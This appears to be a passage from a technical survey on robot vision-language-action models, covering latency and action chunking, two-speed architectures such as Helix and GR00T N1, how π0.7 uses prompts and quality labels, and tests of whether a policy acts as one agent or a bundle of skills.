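Unlike VLAs, world-action models learn to predict what the sensors will show next as well as which action to take. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes both as parts of one probability distribution. With h for what the agent has observed and done so far, g for the task, a for the next action and o′ for the next observation, the rules of probability give

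p(a, o′ | h, g) = p(a | h, g) · p(o′ | h, a, g) = p(o′ | h, g) · p(a | h, o′, g)

In the first version, the model chooses an action and then predicts its result. In the second, it predicts what should happen, such as a cup rising from the table, and then works out which action would cause it.

The second version suggests that the design is attractive because learning to predict o′ requires only video, and there is far more video of people handling objects than there are recordings with motor commands. RT-2's web data was mainly still images and text, which carry little information about how things move. A model trained on video might pick up some of the physical knowledge that RT-2 lacked, such as what happens to a pen when something pushes it. It would still need some recordings with actions to connect its predictions to motor commands.

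However, much of what a video shows is irrelevant to the task, and a model that learns to predict shadows and reflections uses capacity on them. Zhu notes that a world model need not reproduce every detail, and that some predict a compressed description of the scene instead of the image.

Zhu argues for the design mostly on conceptual grounds, and the available comparison does not yet support it. On the WidowX benchmark, Yu and colleagues list 53.1% for VideoVLA, a 2025 system that predicts future video together with actions. Their own plain VLA scored 55.2%, π0.5 57.1% and π0 only 27.1%. These models differ in size and training data, and VideoVLA is an early example, so a gap of a few points on four tasks is weak evidence about which kind of prediction is better.

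## Acting in time: latency, action chunks and two-speed designs

A robot's model must compute each command before the robot needs it. Gato was too slow to do this despite its small size, and many of the vision-language-action models in the last section are several times larger. Their developers either have the model predict many actions at once or pair it with a much smaller network that issues the commands. The second approach raises the question of whether the result is still one model.

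### The time budget

A humanoid robot has to adjust its balance far more often than its arm movements, and can update its interpretation of an instruction far less often. *Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, gives rates of 1,000 commands a second for balance and 200 a second for the joint targets from the control layer above it. Figure's *Helix*, about the previous version, gives seven to nine updates a second for scene and language understanding. The table compares these rates with those of two slower robots from earlier sections.

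| Job | Updates per second | Time for each | Steps that pass in 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance (Helix 02) | 1,000 | 1 ms | 200 |
| Arms, hands and torso (Helix) | 200 | 5 ms | 40 |
| Two arms folding laundry (π0) | 50 | 20 ms | 10 |
| Single WidowX arm | 5 | 200 ms | 1 |
| Scene and instruction (Helix) | 7–9 | 110–140 ms | 1 |

Models with billions of parameters are too slow for most of these jobs if they compute one command at a time. *OpenHelix* (Cui, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that RT-2 produced one to three commands a second with 55 billion parameters and about five a second with 5 billion. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that a version of OpenVLA that other researchers had optimised for speed still took at least 321 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. π0 needs 46 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics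 card to process its inputs, before it generates any movement. Running the model on a remote computer adds 30 to 100 milliseconds of network time, according to *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (2026).

The inference delay d is the number of control steps that pass between a camera image and the plan based on it:

d = ⌊δ · f⌋

Here δ is the total inference time in seconds, f is the number of commands per second, and the brackets mean rounding down. At 50 commands a second and an inference time of 200 milliseconds, d = 0.2 × 50 = 10, so ten actions pass before a new plan arrives. A hand moving at half a metre per second travels ten centimetres in that time. The same model would be one step late on the WidowX arm and 200 steps late when controlling balance, so whether a model is fast enough depends on the job as much as on the model.

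### Action chunks and what they cost

An action chunk gives the robot actions to execute while the model computes the next chunk. π0.5 predicts 50 actions in one pass, enough for one second at 50 commands a second. The robot usually executes only some of them, often half, before switching to a new chunk.

In the simplest arrangement, called synchronous execution, the robot executes the planned part of a chunk, stops, and waits for the next chunk. *Same Path, Less Time* (Chen, 2026) describes a robot that receives 20 commands a second and has an inference time of about 150 milliseconds. It pauses for three steps after every eight it executes, so it stands still about 27% of the time. The pauses also change how the robot moves, and because the human demonstrations had no such pauses, the policy ends up in situations it was not trained on.

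A chunk also delays the robot's reaction to anything unexpected. Suppose a robot executes chunks of 25 actions at 50 actions per second, inference takes 0.2 seconds, and someone moves the cup just after the camera takes an image. The robot waits 0.2 seconds for the chunk based on that image and spends 0.5 seconds executing it. It then needs another 0.2 seconds to compute a chunk that accounts for the move, so it may not react for 0.9 seconds.

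Asynchronous execution removes the pauses by computing the next chunk while the robot executes the current one. In this example, inference would start after the 15th action so that the new chunk is ready after the 25th. The longest reaction time drops to 0.7 seconds, or to 0.4 if each inference starts as soon as the last one ends. But the first ten actions of each new chunk were meant for moments that have already passed, so the robot has to skip them and use later ones. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) gives a smaller example with chunks of 12 actions and a delay of four. The robot executes the fifth to twelfth actions of a chunk instead of the first eight, although predictions further ahead are usually less certain.

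The new chunk may also conflict with the old one. Black and colleagues describe a robot reaching past an obstacle. The old chunk moves the arm above it, but the new one, generated from different random noise, moves the arm below. If the robot switches between them partway, it lurches. Averaging the two makes the movement smoother but may steer the arm into the obstacle, as with the averaged routes around a cup in an earlier section.

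### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue from the old one. It works with flow-matching policies such as π0.5 without retraining them. Take a chunk of 16 actions, of which the robot has executed five, and a delay of four steps:

1. The software estimates the delay from recent ones, using the longest to be safe, and starts inference from the newest image.
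2. The robot will execute the next four actions of the old chunk whatever the model produces. The software therefore freezes them as the first four actions of the new chunk.
3. Seven more actions remain in the old chunk. The model can still change them, but the software pulls the new chunk towards them, more strongly for the earlier ones.
4. The last five actions lie beyond the end of the old chunk, and the model generates them freely.
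5. When inference ends, the robot continues from the fifth action of the new chunk.

In this example, the frozen actions have a weight of 1, the next seven have weights that fall from about 0.71 to 0.01, and the last five have a weight of 0. The problem is similar to inpainting, which means filling a hole in a photograph so that it matches the surrounding picture.

The weights enter at each flow-matching step, when the network predicts a direction v from the noisy chunk A^τ towards a finished one. The software adds a correction:

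v + k · (Y − Â)ᵀ diag(W) · ∂Â/∂A^τ, with Â = A^τ + (1 − τ)v

Y is the remainder of the old chunk, Â is the current estimate of the new one, W holds the weights, and k is the strength of the correction, which has an upper limit. The correction weights the differences between the two chunks and computes which change to the noisy chunk would reduce them. If the frozen actions already rise above the obstacle, the rest of the chunk will tend to do the same. The model still receives the newest image, so it can revise the later actions.

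The extra computation for the correction raised π0.5's inference time from 76 to 97 milliseconds in Black and colleagues' tests, and Chen found an increase of about 1.8 times in a separate implementation.

Black and colleagues tested the method on six real tasks with two robot arms, including striking a match to light a candle, plugging in network cables and making a bed. They also added 100 or 200 milliseconds of artificial delay, which raised the total delay from about six steps to about 11 or 16. They tested each method ten times per task at each delay it could run with, 480 attempts in all. The main measure was throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken.

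Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, and its throughput did not fall as delay was added. Synchronous execution slowed steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that averaged overlapping chunks could not run with any added delay, because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's safety stop. Real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than synchronous execution even when the team subtracted the time synchronous execution spent paused, which suggests it made fewer mistakes. Its advantage in final score was large on the match task, the only one that allowed no second try.

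These are good results for a method that needs no training, though they come from the company that developed it. They show that a robot can tolerate a delay of about a third of a second on tasks like these. Shirts, cables and pillows mostly stay put until the robot touches them, so an image that old is still nearly correct. Real-time chunking also beat the alternatives in a simulated benchmark with throwing, catching and balancing, but Black and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot that walks.

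### Reducing the cost and the staleness

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, removed the extra computation by simulating delays during training. The model receives the actions the robot is already committed to and learns to continue from them, so it needs no correction at run time. This version did better than the original at longer delays in simulation and about as well at building boxes and making espresso with real robots. Unlike the original, it requires retraining.

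In both versions, the new plan still starts from an old observation. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) points out that two chunks can line up perfectly in time even though the robot's actual position has drifted from the one the model used. In *FutureRTC*, Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026) try to predict what the model should receive instead. Their software adds the committed actions to the last known position, corrects the result with a small network, and shifts the features of the old camera image to where the robot's movement should have carried them. The main model then plans from this predicted scene. Jiang and colleagues report smoother movement and higher success rates, but the prediction relies on the old image and the robot's own planned motion, so it can't account for a person moving the cup during the delay.

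*React When You Need To* (2026) instead changes when the software calls the model, using events in the scene rather than a fixed schedule.

Delay also limits how fast a robot can carry out its plan. People usually demonstrate tasks slowly and carefully, so Chen tried to make robots follow the same path at a higher speed. Suppose the robot moves through its plan at r times normal speed and asks for a new plan every s planned steps. By the time the new plan arrives, the robot has covered r × d planned steps, so it enters the plan at that point. The plan must then last for another s + r × d steps, until its successor arrives. For a chunk of H actions, this gives

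2rd + s ≤ H, or r ≤ (H − s) / (2d)

With 50 actions, a new request every ten and a delay of ten, the robot can move at most twice as fast. Halving the delay would double that limit, although the motors might not keep up.

Chen also found that a speed-up method designed for synchronous execution failed when the robot moved during inference. On one set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 45 of 50 attempts before the change and 20 after it, because the software no longer correctly tracked how much of the plan the robot had carried out. Correcting this raised the number of successes to 47. Chen's full method slows to normal speed while the gripper opens or closes, and it completed 33% more tasks per unit of time with π0.5 than the best alternative, without lowering the success rate. All of these results came from simulations with artificial latency.

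### A slow network and a fast one

Two-speed designs handle the delay by dividing the work. A large VLM interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second, and a much smaller network turns the VLM's latest output into motor commands. Developers often call these parts System 2 and System 1, after a psychological theory of slow and fast thinking.

Helix is the clearest example of a two-speed design. Its System 2 is a VLM with seven billion parameters that produces a single vector seven to nine times a second. System 1 has 80 million parameters and sends commands for 35 degrees of freedom 200 times a second, or about 25 times for each new vector. System 1 also receives the camera images directly, so it can respond to a slipping object before System 2 has processed another image.

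Figure trained both parts together on about 500 hours of demonstrations, using the error in the final movements to adjust the weights of System 1 and, through the vector, those of System 2. During training, the team gave System 2 older observations than System 1, matching the gap to the delay on the real robot. System 1 therefore learned to work with slightly outdated guidance, much as training-time chunking teaches a model to expect delay.

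Figure says that the robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar household objects using one set of weights, and that Helix runs as fast as the company's fastest single-task policies. The announcement supports a claim of equal speed, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show that Helix performs as well as those policies.

*GR00T N1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes an open 2.2-billion-parameter model for humanoids and other robots. The VLM has 1.34 billion of those parameters and runs ten times a second, while an action module produces commands at 120 a second. The model generates a chunk of 16 actions in about 64 milliseconds. Those actions last about 133 milliseconds, so the next chunk can be ready before they run out.

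Cui and colleagues do not count GR00T N1 or π0 as true two-speed systems, because the fast part does not receive fresh images of its own. The dispute is partly over a label, but the difference affects reaction time. GR00T N1's action module gets joint readings directly but visual information only through the VLM, so a rate of 120 commands a second does not mean that the robot can respond to new camera images that often.

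### In the cloud and on the robot

In the first Gemini Robotics model, a large backbone runs in a data centre, and a smaller decoder on the robot turns its output into movement (*Gemini Robotics*, 2025). Google reduced the backbone's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds, partly by distilling a larger model into it. The full path from camera image to action chunk takes about 250 milliseconds, or 12 steps at the robot's 50 commands a second.

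Despite that delay, the model did well at folding cloth and wrapping a headphone wire. Without fine-tuning for individual tasks, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on 10 of 20 tasks. It clearly beat two policies that Google trained on the same robot data and ran on a local computer, one of them a version of π0. Google credits both the data and the larger, more capable backbone. The comparison cannot separate their effects, but it suggests that for slow tabletop work, a better model can be worth a longer delay.

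Helix runs entirely on two low-power processors inside the robot. This avoids network delay and keeps the robot working if the connection drops, but it limits the model to a size the robot's own computer can run. *Speculative Policy Orchestration* proposes a compromise in which the cloud sends actions ahead of time and a small program on the robot checks them before use.

### An action network with its own memory

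Most of these systems predict each chunk from the current images and joint positions, with no record of how the robot got there. *AR-VLA* (Hu, Zaech and colleagues, 2026) gives the action network a running memory of the robot's recent positions and movements. The network predicts one action at a time from that history and the latest output of a three-billion-parameter VLM. Each VLM output is labelled with the time of its image, so the network can account for the image's age.

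The VLM takes about 70 milliseconds per image and the 300-million-parameter action network takes about 29 milliseconds per action, and the two can run in parallel. Hu and colleagues first trained the action network on recorded movements, without images or instructions, and then connected it to the VLM. With the same amount of later training, skipping this first stage lowered the success rate on simulated WidowX tasks from 61.5% to 37.5%.

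When the network always had its full history in training, it predicted recorded actions accurately but completed none of the tasks. It had probably learned to continue its own past movements and ignore the images, which fails as soon as one movement is slightly off. Hiding a random 60% of the history during training gave the best results.

Hu and colleagues also trained versions of π0.5 and π0 with FAST tokens on the same data and VLM, and these scored 51.0% and 49.0%. Each model made 96 attempts, and AR-VLA succeeded ten more times than the better of these two, which could be chance. The evidence that memory helps is stronger on tasks that require it. In one, the robot had to cover a battery with a cup and then stack a second cup on top, when it could no longer see the battery. AR-VLA did much better than policies without a history, which tended to go back and forth between the two halves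 of such tasks.

AR-VLA's movements were somewhat smoother too, but Hu and colleagues compared it with simple chunking rather than real-time chunking. Their real robot also needed only five commands a second, too slow to test how well the design meets tight deadlines.

### One model or two services

A planner such as PaLM-E and a policy such as RT-1 are separate services. The planner sends the policy instructions as sentences, so a person can read them, test either part alone, or replace RT-1 with any policy that accepts the same sentences. But a sentence leaves out most of what matters for delicate movement, and the planner doesn't improve from movement errors unless somebody trains it on them. Gemini Robotics-ER, the reasoning model behind Gemini Robotics, controlled arms by writing code and failed all nine attempts to fold a dress without examples, mostly because its grasps were too imprecise.

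Helix's two parts differ in size and speed and run on different processors, but neither is much like the separately testable, reusable parts that Drexler had in mind. The vector that connects them gets its meaning from the training of the two networks and has none outside the pair, so Figure could not put a different VLM in place of System 2 without at least training a new connection.

Experiments by Cui and colleagues show how much such a connection depends on training. They joined a seven-billion-parameter VLM to a small robot policy developed by other researchers. When they trained the whole system without first training the layer between the two parts, it completed no tasks. When they trained that layer first, the system worked, and they could measure what the large model contributed. The table gives the average number of simulated tasks, out of five, that the robot completed in a row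 over 1,000 sequences.

| System | Standard instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Small policy alone | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| With the VLM, one call per ten steps | 3.45 | 2.26 |
| With the VLM, one call per 60 steps | 3.44 | 2.20 |

The VLM helped a lot with unfamiliar wording but little otherwise. Performance was almost the same whether the software called it every ten steps or every 60, the maximum length of a task. Cui and colleagues found that the learned signal between the VLM and the policy mostly summarised the instruction and barely changed as objects moved. Despite this connection, the VLM in this system worked much like a separate language service.

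That result may not hold for Helix, whose parts were trained together from the start, and it came from an old VLM. In a smaller test, removing the VLM's images lowered the score considerably, so the VLM was not just processing text. Perhaps it needed one image to identify the right object and gained little from later ones. Either way, a shared training signal does not guarantee that the large model guides the movement from moment to moment.

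Training the parts together can also damage the VLM. Cui and colleagues tested their system on 100 sequences of reworded instructions. It completed an average of 1.74 tasks per sequence when they fine-tuned the VLM, and 2.13 when they froze it and trained only one added token. Knowledge insulation tries to prevent this same loss of general ability.

The independence test depends on how the fast part was trained and what it can do. Helix's System 1 handles every task the robot performs and learned from the same human demonstrations as System 2, so Helix does not rely on a specialist for control. GR00T N1's action module passes for the same reason, but NVIDIA fine-tunes the model on data for each robot body. This produces separate copies of the weights, which count against independence more than the two speeds do. AR-VLA's action network is a borderline case because it was first trained alone,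 but it learned from recordings of many tasks and cannot follow an instruction without the VLM. A system whose planner sends text to a separate policy passes only if that policy is itself a generalist, not a set of specialist skills.

Helix 02 depends on a specialist network called System 0, which has ten million parameters, keeps the robot balanced and carries out System 1's joint targets 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning and more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, and reports that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. System 0 is a service in almost exactly Drexler's sense, although Figure calls Helix 02 a single neural system and the robot spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher without help. System 0 learned one job separately, and it receives joint targets, which have a fixed physical meaning,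 rather than a private vector. Figure could therefore retrain System 1 for new household tasks and keep System 0 as it is.

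## How instructions select behaviour: one agent or a bundle of services

A robot facing a sink full of dishes could wash them, stack them or throw them away, so its policy needs an input that selects the task. In the general form π(a | o, c), this input is the condition c, which can be a sentence, a number, a demonstration, a picture or a label.

Whether "one model" is a good description of the network depends partly on how it uses the condition c. The network could store a separate behaviour for every condition in its training data, which would make it a bundle of services in a single file. Or it could combine what it learned from many tasks to handle a condition it has never received, as people would expect of a single agent.

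### Ways to specify a task

| Condition | Example | Can it specify a task absent from training? |
|---|---|---|
| Task number | Task 37 | No, because an unused number has no meaning |
| Demonstration | Part of a successful episode, as in Gato | Yes, but somebody must perform the task first |
| Sentence | "Put the spoon in the bowl" | Yes, by combining familiar words |
| Goal image | A picture of the folded shirt | Yes, but it leaves out how to get there |
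| Speed and quality labels | 2,000 time steps, quality 5 | No, they only select a way of doing a task |

Developers can make task numbers more useful by having the network learn a short code for each task. *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training* (2022) describes a simulated runner trained at several target speeds. Mixing the codes for two speeds made the runner move at a speed in between, but the method could extrapolate only slightly beyond the trained range.

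Sentences are more flexible, since a user can request something nobody has demonstrated, but they leave out most of the movement. "Open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grip the handle, and describing exactly how a neatly folded shirt should look would take a long sentence.

### What goes into π0.7's prompt

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, accepts sentences, goal images and labels together. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters. A VLM with four billion processes the images and text, and an action expert with 860 million generates chunks of 50 actions by flow matching. The prompt can include:

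- the task and the current step in words, such as "clean the kitchen" and "open the fridge door"
- up to three subgoal images, which show what the cameras should see a few seconds later or at the end of the step
- labels for the length of the episode, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot makes a mistake in this part of it
- the control mode, which determines whether the model outputs joint or hand movements

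For example, a prompt for peeling vegetables might specify the step "pick up the peeler", a quality of 5, no mistakes and a length of 8,000 time steps, which is 160 seconds at 50 commands a second.

During training, the software randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the model also learns to work with incomplete prompts. Only a quarter of the examples include subgoal images, and 15% have no speed, quality or mistake labels.

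Other networks supply much of the prompt when the robot runs. A second model with the same architecture as π0.7 writes the steps, unless a person does. A world model, which here means a network that predicts future images, generates the subgoals. It started from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7, although Ai and colleagues call it lightweight. The world model takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre chips to produce a set of images, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. π0.7 can run without subgoal images, but any result that depends on them comes from a system of several models.

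### Learning from slow and failed attempts

Gato's developers discarded weak episodes in several environments, whereas Ai and colleagues kept such episodes and labelled them. Suppose 40% of the recorded attempts at folding a shirt are neat and 60% are sloppy. Without labels, the policy at the start of an attempt learns the mixture

π(a | o) = 0.4 · π(a | o, neat) + 0.6 · π(a | o, sloppy)

and folds sloppily more often than not. With the quality label as part of the condition, the network can learn the two distributions separately, and the user can ask for the neat one. The sloppy attempts are still useful because they show crumpled cloth and missed grasps that a neat demonstration never includes.

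When the robot runs, the software always asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes. It sets the length to the 15th percentile for the task, meaning that only 15% of the recorded episodes were shorter. On dexterous tasks, it can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. The network computes one direction for adjusting the noisy action chunk with the labels, g₁, and another without them, g₀. The software then uses

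g₁ + β(g₁ − g₀)

with β between 1.3 and 2.2, which pushes the actions further towards whatever distinguishes fast, careful episodes from ordinary ones.

Ai and colleagues tested the labels by training eight models to fold laundry. They ranked the demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, each with and without labels. As the dataset grew and its average quality fell, the models trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse. This is good evidence that labels let a policy benefit from data that would otherwise harm it. People still have to grade the episodes and mark the mistakes, but that is much less work than recording new demonstrations.

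### Against fine-tuned specialists

Physical Intelligence had earlier used reinforcement learning to fine-tune separate copies of a predecessor, π*0.6, for laundry, espresso making and box building. A single π0.7 model roughly matched these specialists' success rates and had more successes per hour at building boxes and at the hardest laundry task, folding a button-up shirt. On other jobs, including peeling vegetables and making a peanut butter sandwich, it performed nearly as well as specialists that the company had fine-tuned on demonstrations.

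These comparisons are a much more direct test of whether the general model matches the specialists than those at π0's launch. But they still come from the company that built both kinds of model, and the specialists started from an older model. A copy of π0.7 fine-tuned for laundry might well beat the general version.

π0.7 also learned partly from the specialists it matched. Its training data included recordings of π*0.6 during reinforcement learning, which Ai and colleagues describe as a kind of distillation. Removing all recordings of the robots' own attempts from the training data lowered performance on every task in that comparison, mostly by reducing throughput. π0.7 could therefore replace the specialists in use, but like Gato it fails the independence test.

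### An unfamiliar robot and unfamiliar appliances

To test transfer between bodies, Ai and colleagues had π0.7 fold shirts with two UR5e arms, which are large, heavy industrial arms. The company had other recordings from this robot but none of it folding laundry. Most of the folding data came from a much smaller two-armed robot. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded the shirt successfully in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with the UR5e steered it by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (That figure is slightly puzzling, since the paper reports 30 trials, and 24 successes would give 80% and 25 would give 83.3%.)

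The operators had no practice attempts, so they would probably have improved quickly. They also completed somewhat more of the task on average, 90.9% against 85.6% for π0.7. But for transfer, how the robot moved matters more than the tie. People using the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the cloth vertically, which suits the larger arms better and would not have resulted from copying the recorded joint movements.

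π0.7 did less well on its own with a new appliance. When a user simply asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the task after a few false starts, according to Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person gave one instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The team then trained the step-writing model on these coaching sessions, and the robot performed about as well without the person. It had gained a new task with no new demonstrations of movement, so this is a promising form of cheap extension. The person had supplied the plan, however, so the result is better evidence of recombined movements than of independent problem-solving.

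The air fryer was also not completely new. After a long search, the company found two training episodes in which a robot closed one, along with some related data from an open dataset. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are truly unseen in such a large dataset. They put success at 60–80% for unseen tasks and unseen combinations of task and robot, and often over 90% for familiar ones.

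Variety in the data seems to have helped performance on short unseen tasks. Removing the 20% of robot data with the most diverse tasks lowered that performance much more than removing a random 20%.

### When the scene overrides the words

In some ways π0.7 still works like a service. Each episode starts from a new prompt, and the camera history goes back only about six seconds. The weights don't change while the robot works, so what happens in one episode doesn't affect its behaviour in later ones unless somebody retrains the model.

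The stronger case for a bundle comes from policies that hardly use the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain why this happens by splitting the policy into two factors, with v for the camera images and ℓ for the instruction:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ π_p(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

The probability of a movement, given the scene and the instruction, is proportional to the product of two factors. The first is how likely the movement is in the scene, and the second is how well the instruction fits the movement. Suppose that from the scene alone, a robot would reach for a cup with probability 0.7 and a spoon with probability 0.3. If "pick up the spoon" fits the two movements with values of 0.01 and 0.9, the products are 0.007 and 0.27, so the robot reaches for the spoon about 97% of the time. But if every training scene comes with only one instruction, the network can predict the actions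 equally well from the images alone, so it can minimize the loss without learning the second factor. Instructions are also scarce in the data, since a 20-second demonstration at 50 commands a second supplies 1,000 examples of images and actions but only one sentence.

A network can do surprisingly well without instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that received no instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated household tasks, and one that received them succeeded on 47.8%. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, instead gave fine-tuned models a blank instruction at test time. They compared LIBERO tasks that can largely be inferred from the visible objects with tasks that can't be inferred from the scene.

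| Model | Scene gives task away: normal instruction | Blank | Scene leaves task open: normal instruction | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |

Most of these models use the instruction when the scene alone doesn't indicate the task, and π0.5 depends on it even when the scene is informative. But a model can use an instruction without understanding it. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts.

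Some policies respond to an object's name by going to where that object stood in training, even if it has moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports what six models did when the instruction named a different object in an unchanged scene. OpenVLA-OFT always closed its gripper where the scene's original task required. π0 followed the new instruction in 197 of 200 episodes, going to where the requested object had stood in training. But when that object had swapped places with another, π0 and four other models almost always went to the old place. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in only 42.

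### Training a policy to use new instructions

Xu and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the two factors in order. In APT, the action expert first learns from images and actions alone, while the VLM's weights stay frozen. The network then receives instructions as well, and training continues on all the data. The idea is that once the expert can produce movements, it can learn from the instructions which movement to choose.

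APT and π0.5 were fine-tuned on 30 real demonstrations per task, then instructed to have the robot pick up a named object and place it in or on a named container.

| Test | π0.5 | APT |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 27 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Unfamiliar objects and containers | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Unfamiliar objects, containers and surroundings | 16 of 40 | 28 of 40 |

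APT uses a newer VLM than π0.5, but that doesn't explain the whole gain. In a simulated version of the test, APT scored 84% on unfamiliar objects, compared with 56% without the first stage.

Both policies also performed well with reworded instructions for familiar objects. They differed when one prompt contained two tasks, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing it, then placing a pepper on a plate. π0.5's performance nearly collapsed, and it typically tried to put everything in the box. APT usually moved on to the second task.

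The problem is far from solved. Some instructions in LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO, name a different object from the one in the training task. OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on these instructions, π0.5 about 1%, and the best version of APT about 28%.

Most of this evidence against unity comes from models fine-tuned on small datasets with few instructions per scene, where models have the least need to use language to lower their loss. π0.7 had much more varied data and no fine-tuning for individual tasks. When Ai and colleagues asked it to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what all its table-clearing data showed, it did much better than earlier models. It needed subgoal images to move food from a microwave to a fridge, also the reverse of its training data, so the world model supplied some of the understanding. Broad training may therefore reduce these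 shortcuts, but an independent test of π0.7 on swapped objects would be more convincing.

### What researchers find inside the networks

The case for one agent rests partly on representations that many tasks share. Researchers look for these in a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each input, often using a sparse autoencoder. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of features, almost all of them zero at any moment. A researcher can then fix one feature at a high value while the robot runs, which is called steering, and see whether the behaviour changes.

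Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, found internal directions for concepts such as speed and showed that changing them affected the robot's actions. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports finer control, steering which object a policy selects and where it locates the object. Such control would be hard to explain if the network kept a completely separate program for each task.

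Other features do look like stored episodes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) distinguishes general features, such as a grasping feature that appears in many episodes, from memorised ones tied to a particular object or a fragment of a trajectory. A policy can contain both, so finding a few shared features doesn't show that most of its behaviour depends on them.

Grant and colleagues found that, in models with a separate action expert, the vision-language model (VLM) carried more information about the goal, while the expert mainly controlled movement. In four of five models, editing the VLM's activations restored the choice of goal even when the instruction was blank.

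In one experiment, the researchers recorded the expert's activations during one task and wrote them into the network during another. π0.5 then followed the first task's movements 99.6% of the time, even though its cameras showed the second scene. SmolVLA did so 52.1% of the time and GR00T N1.5 did so 57.0% of the time. In a test on a real robot arm, the researchers also moved the object needed for the recorded task 10 to 15 centimetres away from its original position. The arm went to the old position in all 50 attempts, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air.

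Grant and colleagues' conclusion that these policies store motor programs tied to fixed coordinates seems too strong as a description of normal behaviour. The team overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at every step, which left the new scene little chance to affect the output. Without the intervention, the same real robot went to the moved object. The intervention shows that the final layers encode where to move rather than an abstract task, roughly as expected of layers that produce motor commands.

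Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used a gentler intervention: they altered the instruction, restored the original activations in one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the error in the predicted actions. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly when "left" became "right" and comparatively little when a synonym replaced a word. But they also reacted comparatively little when the instruction named an absent object, which a robot that understood the request should notice. The method can detect whether words influence the actions but can't show whether the network interprets them correctly.

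### Three kinds of unity, and how to test for them

"One agent" can mean at least three things. Unity of weights means the same network performs every task, which anyone can check in the model files. Unity of competence means that what the network learned for one task is available for others. Unity of goals means the system pursues the same aims across tasks. Gato had unity of weights but little unity of competence. A person who works for several clients has both, without permanently adopting any client's goals.

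Recombination is the most direct test of competence. If a team has ten actions and ten objects and trains on 20 of the 100 pairs, a pure bundle should succeed on about 20, while a policy that recombines skills should also manage many of the other 80. π0.7's results with new appliances and APT's with two-part prompts are evidence of some unity. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) shows that combining π0's internal representations of two instructions can make it perform the first half of one task and the second half of another. The skills could be recombined, even though π0 did not combine them well from an ordinary prompt. In the same experiments, however, the representation of "placing on the stove" sent objects to the stove's old location even when a basket stood there instead.

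Interrupting a task tests whether the robot will follow a new instruction once it is under way. A researcher could change the request at different moments and compare the robot's success on the new task with its success when it starts that task from the same half-finished scene. *ReSteer* (2026) found that once the robot's actions had visibly changed the scene, a simple classifier could identify the current task from the policy's image representations alone. A policy that relies on this cue may continue the old task after the user has changed the instruction. When coached, π0.7 can switch steps on command, but each new step followed naturally from the previous one, so a sudden change of plan would be a harder test.

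Failures that occur together are easier to measure but harder to interpret. If two skills each fail in 10% of conditions and the failures are independent, both should fail together in about 1%. A joint failure rate near 10% would suggest a common cause. In an extreme case, Grant and colleagues found that setting any one layer of X-VLA to zero reduced success to 0% on all four groups of LIBERO tasks. That confirms that the tasks share essential parts of the network, but two specialist models fine-tuned from the same base model could also share a weakness. A more informative test would be to correct a fault, such as poor recovery from a dropped object, using data from one task and see whether the robot also recovers better in others.

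To test whether a robot keeps a goal across jobs, a researcher could tell it in the morning to keep the blue towel dry, then give it several unrelated jobs, one of which would be easier with that towel. I would not expect any policy described here to pass without a reminder, so where the reminder came from would matter more than how the result was worded. π0.7 can put three mugs on a coffee machine one at a time without repeating any, and can count two scoops of beans, but both tasks need memory only within an episode.

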